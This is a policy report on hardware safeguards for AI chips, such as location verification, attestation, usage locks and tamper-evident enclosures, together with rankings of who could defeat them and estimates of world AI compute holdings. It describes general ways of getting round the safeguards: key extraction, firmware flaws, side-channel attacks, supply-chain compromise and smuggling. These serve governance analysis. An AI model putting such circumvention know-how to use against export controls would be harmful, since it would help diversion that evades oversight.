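# AI chip safeguards that stop smugglers, companies and lesser states but not the strongest powers

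## The safeguards and the claim that partial protection is enough

An AI chip safeguard is a feature of an AI chip or its firmware that reports on, verifies or restricts where or how the chip is used. Policy papers usually call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. AI chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, that developers use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export, above all to China, but smugglers have taken restricted chips there anyway. This smuggling is the main reason legislators and researchers want safeguards on the chips themselves.

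Few of the researchers who propose such features expect them to stop everyone. A state with a first-rate semiconductor laboratory can open a chip, probe its circuits and probably defeat the manufacturer's safeguards. The question is whether the safeguards are still worth adding. Door locks are worth fitting even if the best burglars can open them, because most burglars are not very good and picking one lock does not open the others, but neither reason automatically applies to chips.

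### Why governments can control chips, and what they cannot see

Computing hardware is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, gives the usual reasons. Training a large model takes big installations that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, but an algorithm is harder to withhold because anybody can copy it. Engineers can also count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, which gives a rough measure of its abilities.

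Advanced chips also have few makers. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants produced chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres, and at the leading edge Taiwan's TSMC dominated, with Samsung and Intel its only competitors. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that because a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the best chips, a small number of governments could get a safeguard into every one of those chips. That control may weaken, because China is investing heavily in its own plants and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given capability needs. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that selling to many small buyers, instead of a few large data-centre operators, will make the chips very hard to find later.

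The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It sets performance thresholds, and exporters need a licence to send chips above them to China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which score below 21,000 on its scale of processing performance and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. Quartz (2026) reported the bureau's position that the licence requirement also covers companies with headquarters in China, and their subsidiaries, anywhere outside the United States.

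Officials see very little of what happens to chips after they are sold. Chips pass from Nvidia to server builders, and often on to distributors and a diffuse network of small resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. Exporters screen customers against an official blacklist, but this works poorly, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), because a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can need years to expose one and add it to the list.

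Ansari describes the same gap more generally. The controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips, but they don't provide the means to do any of this. More staff would help, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027 would make up the shortfall.

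### Location verification

Proposals for closing the gap would detect where a chip is, detect whether anyone has tampered with it, or stop it from working.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. CNAS gives the example of confirming that a chip is not in China without learning which building it is in or what it is computing.

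Avellar and Grunewald stress that their mechanisms only detect violations and that investigators have to do the rest. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to location checks, so diversion in transit goes unnoticed until the chip fails to appear where it should. Operators can also blur a chip's position by sending its replies along a roundabout route, but added delay can only make the chip look further away than it is. Operators cause more trouble if they shorten the reply time with private high-speed fibre or control one of the servers that do the timing.

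Cost is not a major obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites the same earlier study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne but gives a lower figure of less than $1 million for setup and upkeep over several years. Both estimates are trivial compared with the profits of a large chip maker.

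Location verification is also the one safeguard that is nearly finished. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*, Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built a version that data-centre operators could choose to install. Jacobs objected in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator with something to hide would decline. Nvidia has since partly addressed this objection. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol if they wanted official partner status. By the end of the month, Nvidia had extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, then covered more than 100,000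 GPUs, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

That figure measures how far the software has spread but, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes, not how well it stops diversion. Nvidia has not announced a timetable or said how auditors will check locations. Even a verified location does not show who is using the chip, since a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any chips.

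Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act, a bill on the location of exported chips, to the annual defence legislation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation. Nvidia now ships a product that works on the same principle, which is better evidence of feasibility than either statement, at least for operators who cooperate.

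### Tamper-evident modules and attestation

A location check is only as reliable as the chip's signature, which is part of a broader technique called attestation. In attestation, a chip sends a signed statement that proves its identity and state to someone far away. The chip holds a private key, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key with a certificate. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the firmware, and signs the hash with the private key. A verifier can then check the signature, trace the certificate back to the manufacturer and compare the hash with the approved one. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* documents this procedure for the switch units in its GB200 server racks, where separate components sign for the firmware of the board controller, the boot software and the switch.

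All of this depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracts it can sign in the chip's name from any computer, so a chip in one country could appear to answer from another. Some proposals therefore add physical protection around the key, which can be tamper-evident, meaning it shows that somebody attacked it, or tamper-proof, meaning it resists the attack. CNAS recommends starting with tamper evidence, which it thinks could be enough wherever inspectors can look at the chips from time to time, and hardening later generations until inspections matter less. Like location verification, tamper evidence is a form of detection, but it also requires that somebody can inspect the chips. A company that hopes to evade a rule quietly therefore has reason to fear a broken seal, while the operator of a data centre that no inspector will ever enter does not.

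Half of these safeguards already exist. Nvidia's H100, on sale for several years, has keys fused in at manufacture, accepts only signed firmware and produces attestation reports. But Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and Ansari cites a finding by the research institute RAND that they do not protect the GPU from physical attack. CNAS estimated that leading firms could fix this in 18 months to four years. Ansari adds four years before enough of the new chips would be in service. The total is five and a half to eight years, and the supply chain may not stay concentrated for that long.

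### Usage locks

A usage lock stops a chip from working unless it keeps receiving valid permission. In the CNAS design, a security module on the chip checks for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and blocks the chip if the licence has lapsed. In a variant called offline licensing, the chip uses up its licence as it computes, and slows down or switches off when the licence runs out. In RAND's version, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance.

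The most deeply embedded design comes from the researcher James Petrie, who proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would control an essential piece of logic and switch it off when the block's allowance reaches zero. Ansari reports a figure of about 40,000 transistors per block, so ten thousand blocks would take 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that this figure is too low, because designers would also have to defend each block against attackers who read secrets from its power consumption or disrupt it with voltage spikes.

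A usage lock stops a diverted chip that never contacts its maker, because the chip's permission to run expires. A location check only leaves a missing entry, which somebody has to notice and pursue. *The Closing Window* proposes combining the two, so that new chips must attest to their location to function. CNAS also describes a partial lock that would cap fast communication between chips outside an approved group. Each chip would still work, but a buyer could not assemble a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Ansari rates the on-chip version of this cap as speculative and expects better methods of training across slow connections to weaken it.

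Locks for AI chips still exist only as designs. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock processor features. Nvidia has said of its own products that "there is no kill switch", and it opposes any requirement to add one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

### The four premises

Supporters of imperfect safeguards seldom set out their reasoning as an argument. Avellar and Grunewald hold that a mechanism can be useful even if people can evade it, provided that it makes evasion more costly. Ansari asks that circumvention cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, and that it leave traces when a state attempts it. In full, the claim that partial protection is enough needs four premises:

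1. Attackers differ greatly in ability.
2. The weaker ones account for enough frontier-relevant compute, or enough of the danger, to matter. (Frontier-relevant compute means enough chips, usable together, to train or run models close to the best of the day.)
3. Stopping the weaker ones does not depend on stopping the strongest.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost in money, trust and new security flaws.

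The least contested part of the claim is that attackers differ in ability. A state laboratory that edits circuits with an ion beam is plainly more capable than a company that tampers with firmware.

Whether the weaker attackers matter depends partly on how much computing power they have. If the United States and China own nearly all the chips, a safeguard that works only on everyone else constrains little computing power. A terrorist group might do great harm with very little, but safeguards are least useful against such a group because it needs few chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) concede in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that motivated actors will always get some chips that lack safeguards. The argument therefore requires actors who have enough chips to approach the frontier but lack the skill to break the safeguards on them.

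The claim that partial protection is enough assumes that weaker attackers can't benefit from the strongest attackers' ability to break the safeguards. This is the premise most likely to fail without warning. It holds if attackers must laboriously break each chip separately. It fails if a state laboratory spends heavily to find a flaw once and the result is a file that anyone can install. A state could also unlock chips and pass them on, or sell its own chips that never had a safeguard.

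The safeguards differ in cost and in how much suspicion they raise. Location verification is inexpensive, but even discussion of it led China's cybersecurity regulator to summon Nvidia and ask whether its chips contained backdoors. Usage locks raise more suspicion because whoever can withhold licences can shut down another country's data centres, and whoever steals the signing keys may be able to do the same. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political and thinks better engineering cannot resolve it. CNAS, which favours safeguards, cites as a warning the Clipper chip, an encryption device from America's National Security Agency with a built-in way for officials to read private data. The fourth premise may therefore hold for location checks but not for usage locks.

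### The stricter demand

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets a much higher standard. It proposes a design called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that all the chip's traffic must pass through. That processor could certify facts about the chip's work, such as an upper limit on the computation that went into a model, without disclosing the model. It could also enforce rules, which a quorum of governments would have to sign. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the keys and could destroy the chip. The paper calls for the whole design to be open to public audit and to withstand tampering "even from state-level adversaries".

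They need that standard because they hope to bind rival powers, which hesitate to restrain their own AI industries without assurance that the other side is doing the same. There is no inspector whom both sides would trust, so the device is meant to take the inspector's place. Suppose that China certifies through its chips that it has trained no model above an agreed size. If American officials believe that a Chinese laboratory could forge the certificate, it gives them no assurance, even if no one ever forges it. China also has to be sure that the United States cannot use the device to spy on its data centres or shut them down. The third premise does not help here, because the strongest attackers are the parties to the deal.

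In their 2025 report, the same researchers sketch a simple game-theoretic model of such an agreement. The agreement holds if cheating is detected quickly enough to keep a defector's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, provided that the parties see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination and do not value victory at much more than one and a half times the existing balance of power. These thresholds come from the model's assumptions, not from evidence about states, but the model still shows why undetected tampering is the main danger. Ansari proposes a lower standard, even for rival powers, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under this standard, safeguards need not stop a signatory from attacking its own chips, as long as the attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

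Petrie and colleagues allow that early versions may have to compromise on security, that locks, seals and cameras could serve at first, and that less secure versions could help with domestic regulation. Their first prototype, at under $5,000 a unit, was not meant to meet the full requirement. Even a perfect enclosure would not bind a great power indefinitely, because a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing new ones without the device.

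## What each kind of attacker can do to a chip

A safeguard that stops only some attackers is much more useful if there is a wide gap between those it stops and those it doesn't. If the gap is narrow, a determined smuggler can get past the safeguard by hiring one more engineer. Published rankings of attackers put the gaps in different places because some rank attackers by technique, some by money, and some by how much they mind being caught.

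Chip security usually protects a device's owner from outsiders, but with chip safeguards the owner may be the attacker, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Owners keep the chip in their own building and can spend as long as they like attacking it. If they have many chips, they can afford to ruin a few.

Some chip makers, including Nvidia, did not design their products to resist attackers with physical access to the machine. Trusted execution environments, which are private, sealed-off areas of a processor, work only if nobody who can touch the machine attacks it, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which discusses their use in blockchain services. Academic researchers have repeatedly broken the confidential-computing features of commercial processors,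 sometimes with tools anyone can buy, and makers generally don't promise that these products will stop sophisticated physical attacks.

### Ranking by technique

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The lowest is companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They modify firmware where the checks on it are weak, disguise their workloads, or exploit mistakes in how the chip validates licences, but they don't physically tamper with the silicon. Ansari thinks known techniques can stop them, chiefly the signed-firmware checks that the H100 already has.

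O'Gara and colleagues list attacks on licences and suggest a remedy for each. Operators might write their own licences, so the provider signs every licence with a private key and the chip checks the signature. They might reuse an old licence, so each one carries a number and the chip rejects numbers lower than the last one it used. They might copy one licence to many chips, so each licence names the device it is for. All these remedies depend on memory that the owner cannot rewrite. An owner who can tamper with the meter that counts usage, or with the circuit that slows an unlicensed chip, does not need to forge a licence.

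Makers can usually repair a flaw in firmware after the sale, but a flaw in the silicon lasts as long as the chip does. In the CNAS design, the security module would block a chip with out-of-date firmware, so owners could not keep a flawed version on purpose.

Ansari's middle tier contains well-funded non-state groups in countries where the authorities leave them alone. These groups can also attack chips physically, but only selected ones. With commercially available tools, they could extract secrets from a small security circuit or make it check a licence incorrectly. Petrie's scattered off-switches are especially vulnerable to such attacks. A single enclosure around the whole chip lets designers concentrate on hardening one boundary, but an attacker then has to break only that boundary.

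The top tier contains states with failure-analysis laboratories, which chip makers use to find out why a product has failed. The same equipment can remove a chip's packaging, probe its wires and edit its circuits. Ansari accepts that states can do all this, but argues that doing it to thousands of chips, one at a time, would be economically implausible even for them.

Ansari's requirement that circumvention cost more than compliance suits companies better than smugglers. A company that could comply will compare the two costs. A smuggler's customer in a restricted country usually has no lawful way to comply, and so compares the cost of cheating with the value of the chips, which can be far more than a licence fee and rises when chips are scarce.

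### Ranking by fear of discovery

In their CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers distinguish three settings in which attacks take place. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are caught.

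This scheme leaves out skill, but it accounts for the fear of exposure, which tamper evidence depends on and Ansari's tiers mostly leave out. It also allows the same chip or actor to move from one setting to another without any change in skill. A cloud company in Southeast Asia that serves a forbidden customer has to stay covert as long as it wants more deliveries from Nvidia. If it sells the chips to a buyer in a country that American officials cannot enter, the setting becomes open.

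O'Gara and colleagues say hardware safeguards may be most valuable in adversarial settings, where governments cannot rely on the law. Attackers in those settings also have the least reason to hold back. In a minimally adversarial setting, an ordinary audit might do the same job.

### Ranking by resources

RAND built its scale for a different purpose, which was to help AI companies protect model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model, from thieves. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) has five levels of "operational capacity". Each sets an upper limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation:

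- **Level 1:** one person with limited professional expertise, several days and $1,000.
- **Level 2:** one broadly capable professional, several weeks and $10,000.
- **Level 3:** ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million.
- **Level 4:** 100 people from various professions, a year and $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover and access to communications networks.
- **Level 5:** 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, several years and $1 billion.

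The levels describe operations, so one actor can work at several levels. RAND believes that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but it reserves level 5 for the few operations that the most capable states care about most. A top power would therefore use its full strength against a chip safeguard only if defeating the safeguard became a national priority. That is easy to imagine for China, which has spent years trying to get round American chip controls, but not for most other uses of a captured chip.

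RAND's scale fits chips imperfectly because it assumes that outside attackers start with no access to their target. Insiders have far less money and expertise than criminal syndicates, but RAND puts both at level 3 because insiders already have access to sensitive resources. A chip's owner has similar access, so a small firm with a few thousand dollars and a rack of its own chips may be more dangerous to a safeguard than its budget implies.

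The scale is also least certain in the areas that matter most for chips. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what levels 1 to 3 can do than about levels 4 and 5. They agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but poorly about physical access and supply chains, and they were especially divided over attacks that infer secrets from a device's physical behaviour.

### Where the rankings disagree

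The CNAS settings describe behaviour, not actors, so assigning an actor to one requires judgement. RAND names some actors, such as criminal groups, terrorists and intelligence agencies, but gives ordinary companies no level of their own.

| Actor | Ansari: technique | CNAS: likely setting | RAND: resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Tier 1: firmware and licence logic | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Level 3 or above for large firms, with an insider's access to their own chips |
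| Smugglers and other non-state groups | Tier 2: physical attacks on selected chips | Covert while they need suppliers, open afterwards | Levels 2 to 3: up to ten people and $1 million |
| Lesser states | No separate tier | Covert for licensed buyers, open for sanctioned states | Up to level 4: 100 people and $10 million |
| Top powers | Tier 3: laboratory attacks and supply-chain compromise | Covert inside an agreement, open outside one | Level 4 often, level 5 rarely: 1,000 people and $1 billion |

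The sharpest disagreement is over where to rank companies. Ansari puts them in the lowest tier, but by money many would rank well above smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues note that each frontier AI developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its efforts. Such a company could pay for any physical attack that Ansari assigns to the middle tier. It holds back because its executives can go to prison, it cannot do without its suppliers, and its employees might talk. Ansari's lowest tier therefore describes what companies are willing to do, and a company that stopped fearing discovery would belong in a higher tier even if its technical knowledge had not changed.

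Ansari and RAND also differ on how much of an attack a state can reuse. Ansari stresses that a state has to edit chips one by one. RAND stresses that a state develops a capability once and then uses it many times at a much lower marginal cost, so analysts who quote the full price of an attack overrate the barrier for states. Both can be right if the attack requires physical work on each chip, because the state can reuse its knowledge and equipment but still has to handle every chip. The claims conflict if the laboratory work exposes a flaw that software can exploit. The cost of unlocking chips in bulk depends largely on whether such a flaw turns up.

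### Whether an attacker can buy skill

Smugglers can exceed their level on RAND's scale because skill does not always follow budget and they can buy skill they lack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's five levels to the theft of AI research secrets. It gives prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single previously unknown software flaw, depending on the platform. A level 2 budget would cover the cheapest of these flaws, and a level 4 budget would cover the most expensive. None of these studies gives a price for a flaw in an AI chip's firmware, but a buyer would need only enough skill to follow instructions.

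Attackers can buy products that make up for some lack of skill. The 2024 RAND report mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its user full remote control of a device and suggests that even many security professionals do not realise how accessible such attacks have become.

Physical attacks are harder to buy, but states are not the only ones who can carry them out. RAND cites enthusiasts who defeated the copy protection on old arcade-game chips by opening them. Those chips are a poor guide to an H100, whose transistors are far smaller and more densely packed. But some commercial laboratories analyse modern chips for customers, and a company or rich smuggling network could try to hire one, or people who used to work in one.

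Attackers can hire only some of the help they need. A reputable laboratory would want to know why a customer wanted to extract keys from export-controlled chips, and every outsider involved might inform on the customer. The risk of exposure matters most to companies and to smugglers who still trade with the outside world, and much less to a buyer who already operates in the open. Nobody can hire the expertise that defines RAND's top level, because it is years ahead of what is public and belongs to institutions that guard it.

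Weak attackers also benefit from being numerous. RAND's feasibility scores estimate how likely a single operation is to succeed, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If fifty smuggling groups each have an independent one-in-twenty chance of defeating a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. The others benefit only if the successful method can spread, but a safeguard that would probably stop any one group may not stop smugglers as a class.

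### Where lesser states belong

Ansari's top tier covers states "with access to specialised semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories". Read strictly, this leaves out most governments, and Ansari does not say which tier they belong in. They do not fit in the middle tier, because a state can protect its engineers from arrest, keep inspectors out and order a national company to cooperate, none of which a smuggling network can do reliably.

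RAND cites an allegation that North Korea, a lesser state, spends between 10% and 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or roughly $400 million to $800 million a year. That would pay for 40 to 80 operations a year at RAND's fourth level, which cost $10 million each. A single operation at the highest level, at $1 billion, would use up the whole cyber budget for between fifteen months and two and a half years. By this measure, North Korea is far stronger than any smuggler, but it could match a top power only on a single target, and only by giving up its other cyber operations.

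The estimate concerns cyber operations, however, and a state with many hackers may be very good at finding flaws in firmware but have nobody who can edit a modern circuit. It would be a top-tier attacker against a safeguard that relies on software and perhaps a middle-tier one against a well-made enclosure.

Engineers in Taiwan and South Korea could probably do to a chip most of what American or Chinese engineers could, because companies there make the world's most advanced chips and must be able to examine them closely when something goes wrong. Neither state counts as a top power here, because neither can build or buy frontier-scale computing on the level of the United States or China. Both are unlikely to want to attack the safeguards, since their governments are close to Washington and their companies profit from the trade the safeguards are meant to protect.

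The Gulf states that buy large clusters may lack domestic laboratories, but they have the money to hire experts. They also depend on American permission for the next shipment, so at worst they would tamper with chips covertly. "Lesser states" is a useful label for every country outside the two top powers, but it indicates almost nothing about technical skill.

### Compromise before the sale

Ansari believes the more serious threat from states is that they could compromise the supply chain. A state that slips a hidden weakness into a chip during design, manufacturing or packaging gets that weakness in every chip of the production run. This avoids the main obstacle to laboratory attacks, which is that somebody has to work on each chip.

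Somebody at any of the many firms involved in making a chip might alter its design, and customers see only the finished chip. In the process ACM Queue (2020) describes, chip designers license ready-made circuit blocks from outside firms, and blocks from a leading supplier can end up in tens of billions of chips a year. The designers send the finished design to a factory as a file, and the factory or another company converts it into the masks that print the circuit on silicon.

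A state might not have to alter the chip. Anyone who copied the H100's keys as the manufacturer fused them in could later forge those chips' signatures, and a thief with the maker's signing key could approve doctored firmware. RAND treats the theft of such master secrets as an established kind of attack, citing the breaches of Comodo and DigiNotar, two firms that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Intelligence agencies have far more practice at espionage and breaking into networks than at editing circuits.

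Intelligence agencies have also rigged security hardware at the manufacturer before. RAND's examples include Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned a Swiss maker of encryption machines and sold weakened versions to foreign governments. The scheme worked because the spies controlled the manufacturer. Today the United States would have most of that advantage, since Nvidia is American and the leading factories are in friendly countries. China would have to recruit insiders or break into a supplier's network.

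Weaker attackers are much less likely to manage any of this. The experts in RAND's 2026 study judged hardware supply-chain compromise much harder for the two lowest levels of attacker, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. This is modest evidence, since only three of the study's 20 participants listed hardware security as an expertise and the study was about stealing research.

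In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) trace possible attacks on chips from design through manufacture and find that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most harm, and verification by neutral bodies.

### What evidence of tampering can do

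Ansari models the treatment of states on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot physically prevent a member from diverting uranium. The agency keeps accounts of declared material, inspects sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images, so that a state that cheats runs a serious risk of being caught. The equivalent for chips would be a registry that tracks each one from factory to destruction, inspectors who look for signs of tampering, and laboratories that cut open a sample of chips to examine the circuits. A state could still attack its own chips, but it would have to explain the damaged ones and the gaps in the records.

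Tamper evidence is useful only if inspectors check the chips. It therefore works better for an agreement between top powers than for enforcing export controls against them, because inspectors won't see the chips those powers smuggle.

Checking a chip's enclosure, signature and registry entry works better against the attack that Ansari thinks will not scale than against the one that worries him more, a weakness hidden in the chip before it leaves the factory. A chip with such a weakness would pass all three checks. Inspectors could find the change only by comparing the circuits with a design they had reason to trust. Ansari cites an audit framework whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware, but its designers say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

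### Which boundaries hold

The best-supported distinction between attackers is whether they can corrupt a supply chain. Doing so takes access to manufacturers and years of work, which money cannot quickly replace. The top powers can do it, as can any state that hosts a critical factory, but smugglers and most companies cannot.

Companies and non-state groups can't be separated by skill, since a large company can afford everything that a smuggling network can, and usually more. But a company can lose its suppliers and licences, and its executives can go to prison, so a safeguard that produces evidence deters it in a way that it doesn't deter a smuggler's customer. This deterrent lasts only while the company is within reach of someone who would punish it.

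Non-state groups and lesser states differ mainly in how long they could keep attacking chips. Either might hire a specialist to extract one key, but a state can give the specialist a building, a salary and protection from the police for as many years as the work takes. There is no single boundary between lesser states and top powers, because North Korea is strong in software but weak in chip technology, while Taiwan is close to the reverse. Top powers differ from the rest in combining laboratories and money with a willingness to use them on this problem.

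Attacks also tend to become available to weaker attackers over time, as tools improve. RAND gives many examples of states that used a new kind of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered it. A data-centre chip may stay in use for several years and change hands more than once, so a safeguard that only a state laboratory can defeat on the day of sale may have to withstand hired specialists later in the chip's life.

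## How much computing power each kind of actor holds

A safeguard that stops companies, smugglers and lesser states achieves little if those actors have few chips. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so everyone else shares a fairly small remainder. Estimates of that remainder vary because the number of chips an actor owns, the number it uses and the number on a country's soil can differ greatly.

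### Counting unlike chips

Researchers add up different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). They take the most 8-bit operations a chip can perform in a second, divide by the figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes much of the public data on AI computing.

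The H100e unit doesn't account for memory, software or the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of an H200. But it moves data to and from memory so quickly that it may run trained models better than an H100, as Aqib Zakaria argues in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Zakaria also doubts that Huawei's chips always reach their rated speed. If they don't, H100e figures overstate their performance.

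By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e. Buyers were not yet using all of this computing power, because servers take time to assemble and install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

These totals go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, last updated in November 2026. If the whole stock also grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Shares of the total change more slowly, so they are a better guide than the amounts.

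### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which analysts call hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from an estimated 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in chips Google designed itself.

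Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or about 1 million H100e, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. All remaining owners, including large American firms such as xAI and CoreWeave, held slightly under a quarter. Epoch assigns chips by owner rather than location, so an American company's cluster in Europe counts as American.

The companies that build the best models own few of these chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, mostly from the hyperscalers. Google and Meta own their chips but give only part of them to their AI laboratories. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference (running finished models for users):

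| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of all the compute sold by then and 38% to 51% of what was running, depending on the estimate. Epoch's best guess is that the five had under half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta divided its chips about evenly between recommendation and frontier AI.

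Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is the most certain, because the company has disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch has to guess how their parent companies divide up the chips.

Anyone with physical access to a chip can attack it physically, but a customer who rents time on the chip can train a model without that access. OpenAI, for example, could not open up a chip it rents in one of Microsoft's data centres. A rented chip can therefore pass every test for tampering while a customer who would never have received an export licence uses it to train a model.

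### China

Zakaria estimated in April 2026 that China had 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. He added up four sources:

- **Legal imports:** about 460,000 H100e, mainly Nvidia chips that China bought before successive rules banned them.
- **Smuggled chips:** about 452,000, with a range of 193,500 to 1.35 million.
- **Chinese-made chips:** about 904,000, of which Huawei made some 700,000.
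- **Computing power rented abroad:** about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

This is more than twice Epoch's figure of just over 5% of the world total, but the two are compatible. Zakaria's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million H100e, close to Epoch's number. Almost all of the difference comes from smuggled chips, rented chips and the output of smaller Chinese makers, which Epoch's ownership figure leaves out.

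Epoch AI has a separate, slightly higher estimate of smuggled chips, based on indictments, press reports and other evidence. It puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of all the compute inside China.

A day after Zakaria's article, his colleague Nick Corvino reached the same 2.8 million by estimating demand, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses in China required the equivalent of 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Since the chips used for inference are busy only about 55% of the time, meeting that demand takes 431,000 H100e. Adding 128,000 for training gives about 560,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million.

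The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for that last assumption, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Zakaria and Corvino did not compare numbers until they had finished, so neither adjusted his answer to fit the other's, but Corvino concedes that they could both be wrong.

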